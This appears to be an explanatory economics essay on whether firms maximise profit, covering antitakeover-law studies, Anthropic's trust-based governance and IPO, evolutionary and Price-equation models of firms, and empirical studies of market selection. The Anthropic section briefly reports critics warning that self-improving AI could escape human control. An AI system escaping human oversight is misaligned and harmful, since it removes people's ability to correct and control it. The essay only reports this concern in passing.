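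If this is right, managers gave up some profit for comfort, but the evidence does not show that they pursued comfort instead of profit. A return of about 20% is not much below 21%, and the profit result almost disappeared when Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed large and small plants to follow different trends. The results also fit managers who fear risk and so avoid opening new plants, though fear of risk does less to explain why they kept old ones open. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) found the same pattern of rising wages and overheads, but only in industries with weak competition. This suggests that managers can choose a quiet life mainly when their firms face little competition.

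Later researchers have raised a more basic doubt about whether the laws protected anyone. Companies already had a stronger defence, the "poison pill", which lets a board issue new shares to every shareholder except the bidder, making a takeover prohibitively expensive. If a board could adopt a pill whenever it liked, the new laws added little protection.

Catan and Kahan (2016), in *The law and finance of antitakeover statutes*, also found errors in how researchers had classified companies. When they applied Bertrand and Mullainathan's classification to a sample of 2,391 companies, 331 were classified as never protected, but 152 of these were incorporated in states that had passed a business combination law or a law endorsing poison pills. The misclassified companies were unusually small, so the errors could bias the results, not just add noise.

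Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, warned that an earlier set of state laws had already protected many companies before 1982, which confuses any comparison that uses data from those years. Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings partly withstand this criticism, because they got similar results using only data from 1987 to 1995. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, raised an objection that is harder to answer. The original method compares companies that gain protection with a group that includes companies already protected, which is unreliable if the effects of protection grow over time. Baker reanalysed earlier studies with methods designed to avoid this problem and found little evidence that the laws had any material effect.

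The quiet-life study is therefore weaker evidence about managers than it seemed in 2003. Its account of what managers do with freedom is still plausible, but it may not have measured a real increase in that freedom. Jensen and Meckling's argument holds either way, because it depends only on who pays for a decision and who benefits from it.

### Writing another goal into a firm

Some founders want to protect a company from its shareholders so that it can pursue something other than profit. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is one example. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion.

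Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). This duty is hard to enforce because a board can defend almost any decision as a reasonable balance, so Anthropic also changed who chooses the board.

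An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors and can remove them. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the directors it elects could. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The company's seven founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other directors. They decide by majority how to cast it, so four founders can outvote every other shareholder on those matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy.

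The founders also have a lot of money at stake. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they hold about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options. At the reported offer price of $83, their holdings are worth about $141 billion, or roughly 9% of the company. This puts them in much the same position as Ruth after her sale. If they turn down a profitable product, other investors bear about 91 cents of each dollar lost, whether the founders did it for the sake of the mission or because they would rather not deal with the product. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal interest in profit but doesn't help anyone tell which of these two motives they acted on.

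The trust is supposed to tell them apart. Its trustees own no stock, so they have no financial reason to put profit first, but they also have no financial reason to monitor the company well. Anthropic has to rely on their sense of duty and their concern for their reputations.

The terms can change too. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended, and Fortune (2026) noted in June that, under the rules in force before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. The founders' special vote lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once commonly used against hostile takeovers.

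In a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic justifies this structure by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that hurt the company's finances, even in the long term. It also describes safety and advanced capability as mutually reinforcing, which implies that the mission and the business will often favor the same decisions.

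Critics think commercial interests control Anthropic. The day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include Oliver Hart. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the organisers also pointed out that Anthropic presents AI that helps to build better AI to investors as a core advantage. They accused it of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment from The National (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026).

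The critics' strongest example is from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. This promise mattered more than most because a unilateral pause would cost the company money and help its rivals. Someone who sincerely believes the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of the field could also have dropped it, reasoning that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful companies. But that belief would justify almost any profitable decision, so it is hard for an outsider to check whether it is sincere.

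### How to tell whether the structure matters

Useful evidence would come from cases where a firm's mission conflicts with profit. Anthropic has called for the world to build a way to slow or pause frontier AI development, but the investment firm Variant notes in *AI Governance* that a coordinated slowdown would also hold competitors in place while Anthropic is ahead. A purely profit-seeking company might have called for the same thing. Anthropic has also refused to lift some restrictions on the US military's use of its models, which has led to a legal battle with the White House. This is better evidence because angering a government is usually bad for business, but the refusal may reflect what the founders want rather than anything the trust did.

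Evidence that the structure itself has an effect would need to show the trust or its directors changing a decision, such as by blocking a product that management wanted to release or replacing a director who had ignored the mission. A lack of such conflicts would prove little, because managers may behave well knowing that the trust could act, or the trustees may simply approve whatever they see.

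Formal powers can also fail when someone uses them. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and in 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the company's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, brought Altman back within five days. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Their concern was that a board might remove a successful chief executive, but someone who cares about the mission might worry more that the board couldn't remove one.

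Comparing AI companies with and without such trusts would reveal little about the trusts' effects, because there are few such companies and they chose their own structures. A company founded by people who worry about AI would probably behave differently even under ordinary rules. The takeover studies suggest looking for a change that the company did not choose, such as a court ruling that makes public benefit duties easier to enforce in one state, and checking whether a protection adds anything to those already in place. As long as the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and run the company, it will be difficult to tell how much the trust contributes.

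That should become easier once the founders leave. Suppose new managers with no personal attachment to the mission propose something profitable that conflicts with it. If directors chosen by the trust reject the proposal at a real cost to the company, the mission will still be affecting the company's decisions after the people who wrote it have left.

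## How competition could select firms, and whether firms evolve

A firm that keeps losing money eventually closes, whatever its managers' goals, unless someone keeps funding it. An industry could therefore fill up with profitable firms even if half its managers cared little about profit and the rest were guessing how to earn it. Some economists conclude only that surviving firms tend to be better than the firms that closed, while others conclude that they may treat every firm as if it calculated perfectly how to maximize profit.

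### Alchian's argument

The modest version comes from Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces it to Alchian's work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Alchian had tested the usual formulas for predicting the labour needed to build an aircraft, and found that over a run of 1,000 planes they were wrong by 25% on average. With such forecasts, planners could hardly choose the best plan except by luck.

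Suppose Tom can keep selling Wharf Paints' existing primer, which will earn between £20,000 and £60,000, or switch to a new one that could lose as much as £50,000 or earn as much as £200,000. The new primer may be better on average, but the ranges overlap, so either choice could earn more. Tom can decide which range of outcomes he prefers, but he can't follow the instruction "choose whatever will earn most", because he doesn't know today which option that is.

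He may not need to. However Tom made the decision, the company carries on if it takes in more than it spends and runs out of money if it doesn't. Alchian stressed that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the largest possible profits, and that it only has to do better than its actual competitors, so some firms will succeed even if none of them tries hard.

To show how little foresight this requires, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic moves too, although no driver has changed course. An observer who knew where the petrol was could predict the traffic without knowing the drivers' plans.

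An economist can use the same reasoning to predict how an industry will change even if no firm in it changes. Suppose wages rise and every paint manufacturer keeps the same workforce. The manufacturers that already used more machines and fewer workers now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive. The industry ends up with fewer workers per machine, as textbook theory would predict if each firm had recalculated its best mix of workers and machines.

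Luck plays a large part in this account. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the player who won the first toss has lost that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. So a firm's survival for a hundred years is not evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started alongside it.

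Alchian thought that managers copy successful firms rather than act at random. They adopt whatever those firms have in common, such as the usual mark-up or advertising budget. Copying is a reasonable response to uncertainty, and it gives a manager an excuse if things go wrong. It also produces new ideas, because people copy imperfectly and their mistakes sometimes work better than the original.

Managers also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the best policy. He compared them to a short-sighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks. It can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but it may never reach the top of the pile, because it would first have to go down. And if conditions keep changing, a manager can't tell whether his own decisions made this year better than last year.

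Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. According to Levallois, readers of an early draft suggested the comparison with biology, and Alchian later said that the theory did not depend on it.

### Friedman's stronger claim

Milton Friedman, who had refereed Alchian's paper, used the same idea to defend a much bolder claim. *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1953) argues that firms generally behave "as if" they were rationally maximising their expected returns. A manager may decide by habit or guesswork, but if the result happens to match what a maximiser would do, the firm will prosper and have money to expand. Otherwise it will shrink, unless it gets money from outside. Friedman concluded that economists can assume firms maximise profit, even if no manager calculates how to do so.

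Other economists had asked businessmen how they made decisions and found little sign of the calculations described in textbooks. Friedman thought this was like testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long. He judged a theory by whether it predicted what firms do, and he accepted that an assumption could work for one question and fail for another. He expected that treating American cigarette makers as perfect competitors would correctly predict how a new tax would affect prices. The same assumption would have failed during the Second World War, when costs rose and the government controlled prices. Perfect competitors would have cut production, but the cigarette makers increased production because they wanted to keep their share of the market.

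Alchian's argument supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman's. Suppose the best possible way to run a paint factory would earn £100,000 a year, but the best way anyone has tried earns £60,000. Selection could spread the £60,000 method through the whole industry, and every firm would still earn £40,000 less than the maximum. Alchian himself warned that economists might be expecting too much if they thought firms would converge on the choices they would have made with perfect foresight.

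The economist Tjalling Koopmans made a different objection, which Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. He argued that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profit, economists should put selection into their theories and see what follows, instead of assuming profit maximisation.

### Routines and the arithmetic of selection

Selection can change an industry only if something about each firm stays the same for long enough. Animals have genes, but Alchian named nothing comparable in firms, and Levallois notes that critics considered this a serious weakness. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that routines play this role. Routines are regular ways of doing things that persist when staff change, such as how a factory tests a batch of paint or when it cuts its prices.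 Managers can't work out the best policy, so they keep a routine while it performs tolerably and look for another when it doesn't. Firms with profitable routines have more to reinvest, so they grow, and a larger share of the industry runs on their routines.

Most later models in this tradition describe that growth with some version of the replicator equation, as Fontanelli (2023) explains in *Theories of market selection*. In its simplest form, the equation is

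new share = old share × (w ÷ w̄),

where w is a firm's growth factor (1.1 if it grows by 10%) and w̄ is the average growth factor across the industry. In continuous time, a firm's share changes at a rate equal to its share multiplied by the difference between its own growth rate and the average. Either way, a firm gains ground only if it grows faster than average, so it can grow every year and still dwindle in importance.

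Suppose half the workers in the paint industry follow an old routine that yields 10 tins an hour, and half follow a new one that yields 12. Factories with the old routine keep the same number of workers, while those with the new routine take on 10% more each year. In the first year the industry's total workforce grows by 5%, so the new routine's share of workers rises from 50% to 50% × 1.1 ÷ 1.05, or about 52.4%. Average efficiency rises from 11 tins an hour to about 11.048. After 25 years, the new routine has about 92% of the workers.

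If selection were the only process at work, the best routine would eventually replace all the others. Models in Nelson and Winter's tradition usually avoid this by letting firms keep learning, and Fontanelli points out that large productivity gaps between real firms are very persistent.

The replicator equation assumes that each routine stays exactly as it was. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, drops that assumption:

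change in z̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄.

Here z is a trait, in this case tins per hour, and z̄ is its average. Δz is how much the trait changes as a firm carries on or someone copies the firm. "Cov" means covariance, which is positive when firms with more of the trait grow faster, and "E" means an average. The covariance term measures selection, and the term containing Δz measures imperfect transmission.

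In the paint industry, the average of w × z is (1.0 × 10 + 1.1 × 12) ÷ 2 = 11.6. Subtracting w̄ × z̄, which is 1.05 × 11 = 11.55, gives a covariance of 0.05. Dividing by 1.05 gives the same increase of 0.048 as before. If the routines don't change, Δz is zero and selection accounts for the whole increase.

But suppose experienced workers leave and trainers forget steps, so that only half of each routine's difference from the average survives the year. The old routine's efficiency rises from 10 to 10.5, and the new one's falls from 12 to 11.5. The transmission part is then (1.0 × 0.5 − 1.1 × 0.5) ÷ 2 ÷ 1.05, or about −0.024. This cancels half the effect of selection, so average efficiency reaches only 11.024.

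The loss grows much larger over time. With perfect copying, average efficiency climbs towards 12. If the differences halve every year, the factories soon become nearly identical and selection can barely raise the average any further. Assuming each extra tin an hour still adds five percentage points to growth, the average never exceeds about 11.03.

Transmission can also be positive, because firms learn, so an industry can improve even without selection between firms. Some of that improvement may come from selection inside firms. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses a version of the Price equation with one part for selection between groups and another for selection within them. An industry might improve both because its better firms expand and because each firm gives more work to its better teams. This version leaves out transmission, so it fits only if the teams' own routines stay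 the same.

### Selected, but not evolved?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, uses the Price equation to argue that firms do not evolve as animals do. He accepts that incompetent firms go bust, which makes the remaining firms more competent on average. Similarly, stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be in the sky tonight. But nobody expects future stars to contain ingenious devices for burning longer, because new stars don't inherit such features from old ones.

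Something as complicated as an eye requires many improvements, each of which depends on earlier ones, so the earlier ones must last until the later ones appear. DNA makes this possible because it copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. Even so, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread. A company that spins off another passes on some of its character, but much of that character comes from a few important people, such as the chief executive, who can't be copied. If a company hardly resembles its great-great-grandparent, the effects of selection can build up over no more than about four generations. Yudkowsky estimated that corporations had so far had ten generations at most.

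Yudkowsky therefore credited the complicated features of companies to human thought. Counting bits helps show why. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. A full description of Wharf Paints' production line might take thousands of bits, and the engineers who designed the line supplied them. If bankruptcy eliminates all but one in eight paint companies, that selection adds only three more bits.

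This is persuasive about companies that found other companies, but most routines probably don't spread that way. Commenters on the essay objected that firms copy each other's ideas without anything like reproduction, and Harré notes that institutional knowledge passes between organisations as well as down the generations. If a rival can copy Wharf Paints' drying oven in a month, the oven may spread through the industry in a few years, with improvements along the way. Routines could then go through many generations in the lifetime of one company. One commenter cited the argument in Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth* that selection acts on business plans, not companies.

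However, imitation is often slow and inaccurate. Another commenter pointed out that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although its supporters had been promoting it since the 1930s. A rival who copies the drying oven may not notice the cleaning schedule that makes it work.

Franchising makes copying far more accurate. A burger chain gives each new restaurant the same recipes, kitchen layout and training manual, so the hundredth restaurant can be very much like the first. But the chain achieves this by forbidding its restaurants to differ, and selection needs differences. Yudkowsky argued that if a trait hardly varies among self-copying machines, its covariance with growth will be tiny. Similarly, if every restaurant fries its chips for exactly three minutes, no restaurant can outgrow the others by frying them better. Restaurants also copy head office rather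 than each other, so a lucky improvement in one branch spreads only if someone at head office notices it and selects it for the manual.

Acquisitions can spread a routine without anyone founding a company. If Wharf Paints buys a rival and installs its own testing system there, along with people who know how to run it, two factories use the system. Researchers can count this as growth in the Price equation. But the buyer may also destroy what made the rival efficient, in which case the equation's transmission term is negative.

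Yudkowsky's conditions for evolution therefore fit routines better than they fit firms. A modern paint factory clearly contains ideas that build on earlier ideas, but blind selection contributed little to its design, because at almost every step someone had at least a rough idea of what they were trying to improve. Alchian's lucky copying mistakes are an exception, though it is hard to see how they could accumulate into a factory.

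Selection can still matter a great deal even if it produces no new designs. One commenter illustrated this with tiny self-copying robots fitted with a switch to stop them multiplying. A single robot with a broken switch could overrun everything, and breaking a switch takes no ingenuity. Similarly, suppose firms that dump their waste start with 1% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while the other firms stay the same size. After 49 years, the dumpers will have more than half the market, even if nobody copies them or invents anything. So Kuipers's fear of what competition does to corporations does not require corporations to evolve like animals, but it does depend on which kinds of firm selection favours.

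### Which firms survive

Blume and Easley took up Koopmans's challenge by modelling selection among firms. In their model there is no uncertainty, and firms can't borrow or sell shares, so they grow only by reinvesting their earnings. If all the owners are equally patient, a profit-maximising firm drives out any firm that has the same technology but keeps earning a lower return, so Friedman is right about which firms survive. Patience matters because an impatient owner may take so much money out of an excellent factory that a slightly worse one with a patient owner outgrows it.

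However, the survivors may serve their customers badly. Blume and Easley give an example with four firms that turn the same materials into different mixtures of two products. Suppose the products are primer and topcoat, and that boatyards want them in nearly fixed proportions. From one unit of materials, the firms make these amounts:

| Firm | Primer | Topcoat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 |
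| C | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An efficient industry would use only A and B. For example, if A gets a third of the materials and B gets two thirds, they make about 0.37 of primer and 0.7 of topcoat, which is more than D makes from the same amount. But nobody coordinates A and B. If A has too much money one year, it makes too much primer, the price of primer collapses and A takes a loss. The next year A can afford fewer materials, so primer is scarce, topcoat is in surplus and B takes the loss.

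C and D cope better with these swings because their output is more mixed. If whichever paint is in glut is almost worthless, then over one year of scarce primer and one of scarce topcoat, A's money grows in proportion to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and C's in proportion to 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. The figures are 0.05 for B and 0.21 for D. If boatyards are so unwilling to substitute one paint for the other that a 10% rise in the relative price of primer reduces the relative amount they buy by only about 1%, the two efficient firms, A and B, disappear. When Blume and Easley simulated an industry of C and D, a newcomer with A's technology failed even if it started with a third of the capital. But if A and B merged, they would drive out both C and D.

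Nelson and Winter had anticipated this kind of problem. The most profitable way to run a firm can depend on market conditions, and those conditions depend on which firms remain.

Investors could smooth out the cycle by moving money to whichever firm was about to do well. But if all investors forecast perfectly, inefficient firms never get any money, so there are none for selection to remove. If some investors forecast badly, their money can keep inefficient firms going indefinitely. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, one investor expects the prices that would prevail if everyone were rational, while another invests foolishly. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than 99.9% of it.

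These models also assume that no single firm is big enough to affect prices. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that where firms do have market power, a firm can outlast its rivals by hurting them more than it hurts itself, which Schaffer called "spiteful" behaviour.

Suppose Wharf Paints and one rival supply all the marine paint in a region. Each tin costs £10 to make, and the price in pounds is 100 minus the number of tins sold, in thousands. If each company sells 30,000 tins, the price is £40 and each earns a profit of £900,000. Neither could earn more by changing only its own output. Now suppose Wharf Paints makes 40,000 tins and the rival, which has already planned its year, sticks to 30,000. The price drops to £30. Wharf Paints earns £800,000, but the rival earns only £600,000. If the weaker company is the one that closes, Wharf Paints has improved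 its chances of survival by giving up £100,000.

In this example, the company that sells more always earns more than its rival as long as the price is above £10. Selection would therefore favour higher and higher output until the price fell to £10 and neither company made any profit, which would benefit boatyards. The tactic would be pointless in a market with a thousand small firms, because one firm's extra tins would barely affect the price or its rivals.

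Chance causes a different problem for profit-maximisers. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied firms whose earnings are partly random and which fail when their capital runs out. In their model, each extra pound of capital adds less to earnings than the one before, so at some point a profit-maximising owner does better to take money out than to leave it in. This limits the firm's reserves, and Dutta and Radner proved that a run of losses is practically certain to wipe them out eventually, whereas firms that hold back more money may survive forever.

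For example, suppose a company is equally likely to earn £300,000 or lose £100,000 in any year, and the most profitable ceiling for its reserves is £300,000. The owner takes out everything above that. One good year always refills the reserves, but after three bad years in a row the company fails. This is bound to happen eventually, and takes 14 years on average. A more cautious owner starts with the same £300,000 but takes out only £100,000 after each good year. The reserves tend to grow, so a bad run becomes less dangerous over time, and the company has about a 76% chance of never failing.

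The cautious owner still has to persuade investors to put up the money. Dutta and Radner therefore assume that the best firms can earn more than investors demand, which gives their owners some freedom to pursue goals other than maximising profit. That freedom would vanish if everyone could copy the best firm instantly, but it remains if copying takes any time. As new firms keep arriving, the ones that will never fail accumulate, while the profit-maximisers keep failing. Eventually, almost none of the firms in the market are profit-maximisers.

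"Long enough" may be a very long time, and failure need not ruin a profit-maximising owner, who has already taken the money out and can start another company. A firm with large cash reserves is also an attractive takeover target. Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of their model, but thought the threat of one might limit hoarding without ending it.

Kuipers expected the surviving corporations to be the ones that accumulate and protect wealth. This roughly happens in Dutta and Radner's model, but only because the surviving firms' owners give up some of the profit that Friedman expected selection to reward.

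## How strongly markets select firms in practice

Most attempts to measure market selection start from productivity, usually value added per worker. A firm's value added is its revenue minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. If selection favours productive firms, they should grow faster and close less often than their competitors. Researchers have tested both predictions and tried to estimate how much of an industry's productivity growth comes from selection.

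### Splitting up an industry's progress

Suppose Wharf Paints and a rival each employ half the workers in a small industry. Wharf Paints makes 12 tins an hour per worker and the rival makes 10, so the average is 11. A year later each company makes one more tin an hour per worker, and Wharf Paints employs 55% of the workers. The average is now 0.55 × 13 + 0.45 × 11 = 12.1.

Economists split this increase of 1.1 tins with a relative of the Price equation:

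change in average = sum of (s̄ × Δπ) + sum of (Δs × π̄).

Here π is a firm's productivity, s is its share of the workers, Δ marks a change over the year, and a bar marks the average of the two years. The first sum is the "within-firm" part, 0.525 × 1 + 0.475 × 1 = 1. The second is the "between-firm" part, 0.05 × 12.5 − 0.05 × 10.5 = 0.1. So the movement of workers to the more productive firm accounts for about 9% of the increase. If the rival had gained those workers instead, the between-firm part would have been −0.1.

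The split is partly a matter of convention. Suppose only Wharf Paints improves, from 12 tins to 14, while gaining the same workers. The average rises by 1.2, and the formula counts 1.05 of that as improvement and 0.15 as movement. Another common formula counts 1 as improvement, 0.1 as movement, and 0.1 as the effect of the same company both improving and growing.

A small between-firm part doesn't prove that selection is weak, either. In the earlier example, the better paint factories went from employing half the workers to employing about 92% of them in 25 years. But if every factory had also become 2% more efficient each year, the between-firm part would have been only about 18% of the first year's progress.

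### Evidence from four countries

In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues applied the first formula to 2000–2007 records of 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees. They then tested directly whether productive firms' sales grew faster. The percentages below are for the median industry in each country.

| | France | Germany | UK | US |
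|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,371 | 7,296 | 10,428 | 3,049 |
| Between-firm share of productivity growth | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |
| Share of the variance in sales growth that productivity accounts for | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |

Nearly all the productivity growth came from improvement within firms. In the median German industry, workers moved slightly towards less productive firms, which may reflect the country's economic reforms in those years. Selection looked no stronger in Britain and the US than in France, although Britain and the US have a reputation for fiercer competition. No industry stood out across all four countries. In textiles, movement between firms accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France, but its contribution was negative in the other three countries.

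A firm's share of workers is an awkward measure of success, because a company that learns to make the same paint with fewer people may cut staff while gaining customers. This is one reason to look at sales as well. Dosi and colleagues estimated how a firm's sales growth depends on its productivity this year and last year, relative to other firms in its industry. The effect was roughly 0.2 for this year's productivity and −0.2 for last year's. So a company that goes from average productivity to 10% above average can expect its sales to grow about two percentage points faster that year. If it stays 10% above average the next year, the two effects cancel and its sales grow no faster than those of other firms.

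When Dosi and colleagues separated the two influences, changes in productivity accounted for almost all of the 14% to 19%, and the level of productivity for almost none. This is a problem for the replicator equation, in which a firm keeps gaining market share for as long as it is more productive than average. The link was no stronger when they averaged over periods of about four years to give selection more time. Productivity then accounted for about 10% of the variance in France and the UK, and about 15% in Germany and the US.

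Even the 14% to 19% may be too high, because a rise in demand can increase both sales and measured productivity. If a paint company fills a huge order with workers who had been half idle, its sales and value added per worker both jump, although nobody has become better at making paint. Dosi and colleagues tested whether past growth predicts later productivity, and concluded that any reverse causation would probably exaggerate the effect of productivity. But a test based on past growth can't rule out that demand raises sales and productivity in the same year.

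An earlier study seemed to find a much weaker link between productivity and growth. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) followed French and Italian manufacturers from around 1990 to 2004, and the 2015 study summarises its result as productivity explaining 3% to 5% of the variance in growth. Part of the difference arises because the earlier study compared each firm only with itself in other years, so its figure leaves out any tendency for consistently efficient firms to grow faster than others.

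However, much of the gap may come from a misreading. Bottazzi and colleagues treated their measure as a share of the variance their model explained, but their formula divides by total variance. Read as shares of total variance, their results average about 12% for Italy and 13% for France, close to the later figures.

Bottazzi and colleagues also tested the route that Nelson and Winter described, in which productive firms earn higher profits and reinvest them. By the same formula, productivity accounted for about 35% of the variance in profit margins in Italy and 42% in France, but profit margins accounted for only 10% and 7% of the variance in growth. Productive firms do earn more, but many don't use the money to expand. They suggest that competition leaves firms a lot of freedom over whether to invest, export or cut prices. That freedom would also let managers choose a quiet life.

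### Which firms close

The four-country records can't show which firms closed, because a missing entry may mean only that some figures were unavailable. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) uses better data, from a survey of American firms founded in 2004 that followed them until 2011 and recorded whether each had shut down or merged with another. The paper's analysis of closures covers 980 independent firms.

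In a typical year, 9.1% of the least productive fifth of firms closed, compared with 4.3% of the most productive fifth. The gap in survival widens over time. At these rates, a firm that stayed in the bottom fifth for seven years would have a 51% chance of surviving, compared with 74% for a firm that stayed in the top fifth.

Closure was still hard to predict. About 29% of the firms that closed were in the top two fifths for productivity in their final year. Some of their founders may have had better offers elsewhere. Productivity accounted for about 6% of the variation in closure, and profitability for less than 1%. The year and the firm's industry and state together accounted for about 42%. When the researchers added owner characteristics, such as age, education and experience, these mattered more than productivity.

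Among the same new firms, productivity accounted for 19% to 21% of the variance in sales growth, again almost entirely through changes in productivity rather than its level. Closure fit the theory better in this respect, because it depended on the level and hardly at all on changes. A new firm with consistently low productivity is more likely to close, but one with consistently high productivity doesn't seem to grow any faster. Competition may therefore do more to remove weak firms than to enlarge strong ones.

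### Why demand matters as well as efficiency

Value added per worker depends on both how much a firm produces and what it can charge. Suppose Wharf Paints makes 10 tins an hour and sells them for £12 each, while its rival makes 12 tins and sells them for £10. Each takes in £120 an hour, so if their costs are the same they look equally productive, although the rival is better at making paint. Most researchers can't see this difference because their data contain revenues but not prices.

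*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2005 working paper, published in a journal in 2008) used American census records that list quantities as well as revenues. The sample had 17,669 observations of factories between 1982 and 1997, covering 11 products that vary little from one factory to another, including concrete, white bread, raw cane sugar and block ice. For each factory, the researchers calculated physical productivity, or how much it makes from a given amount of labour, machinery, materials and energy. Efficient factories tended to charge lower prices, so their revenues understated how efficient they were.

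Foster and colleagues next measured demand. A factory may sell a lot because customers prefer it or because its prices are low, and a popular factory can also raise its prices, which makes the two effects hard to separate. They therefore used price differences that came from efficiency. If one factory charges less because its costs are lower, its extra sales show how customers respond to price. They then used that response to estimate how much more or less each factory sold than expected at its price, and treated this difference as its demand.

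About a fifth of the factories closed within five years. Demand one standard deviation above average cut a factory's chance of closing by 5 percentage points, while the same advantage in physical productivity cut it by only about 1 point.

Their model shows why an efficient factory can close while a less efficient one stays open. A factory survives if the following index is high enough:

φ = δ − w ÷ ω.

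Here δ is how much more customers value this factory's product than a typical one. The price of its inputs is w and its output per unit of input is ω, so w ÷ ω is the cost of making one unit. Suppose boatyards will pay £4 a tin extra for Wharf Paints' primer because the workshop is next door, and each tin costs £10 to make. Its index is 4 − 10 = −6. Its rival makes a tin for £8 but has no such advantage, so its index is −8. If a factory needs an index of at least −7 to cover its costs, the rival closes even though it is more efficient.

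"Demand" here means whatever price does not explain, so it can include a local building boom, loyal customers, better quality that the records miss, or a lack of nearby competitors. Customers benefit if factories survive because of quality, but not if they survive because there is nowhere else to buy concrete. Some firms may instead stay open because of political connections. The study also tracks single factories, and a firm can close one while continuing to operate elsewhere. It covers only products chosen for their simplicity. Demand could easily matter more for paint or cars, where brands differ more, than it does for block ice.

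### Reasons to think selection is stronger

The four-country study omits much of the effect of selection because its data don't identify new firms or closures. Foster and colleagues found that productivity grew by 5.1% over five years, and that new factories replacing closing ones contributed about 1.35 percentage points of this, or more than a quarter. New factories were more efficient than established ones but charged less, so their contribution appeared to be only 0.9 points when the researchers measured productivity using revenue.

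The firms in the records had also already passed some selection. If paint companies that make fewer than eight tins an hour fail before they have 20 employees, a sample of larger companies will contain none of them, and productivity will seem to matter less than it does. This is a particular concern for the US sample, which included only companies listed on a stock exchange. Dosi and colleagues found signs that selection was stronger among firms with fewer than 250 employees. Among industries where both size groups raised productivity, movement between firms made up a larger share of the smaller firms' contribution than of the larger firms' in 18 of 20 in Britain and 10 of 11 in the US.

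Applying the usual formulas to a sample of firms also gives biased estimates of each part's contribution, as Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026) show in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*. Correcting the bias meaningfully changed their results for productivity growth in India. The four-country figures come from samples too, covering between 55% and 79% of manufacturing jobs in 2005, so differences of a few points between countries probably mean little.

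Another possibility is that researchers are comparing firms that don't compete. Dosi and colleagues point out that Fiat, Audi and Ferrari all make cars, but few people choose between a Fiat 500 and a Ferrari. Value added per worker may differ greatly between Fiat and Ferrari without either taking customers from the other. But if Fiat becomes more productive, it can take sales from other makers of small cars. This would explain why changes in productivity matter and levels don't.

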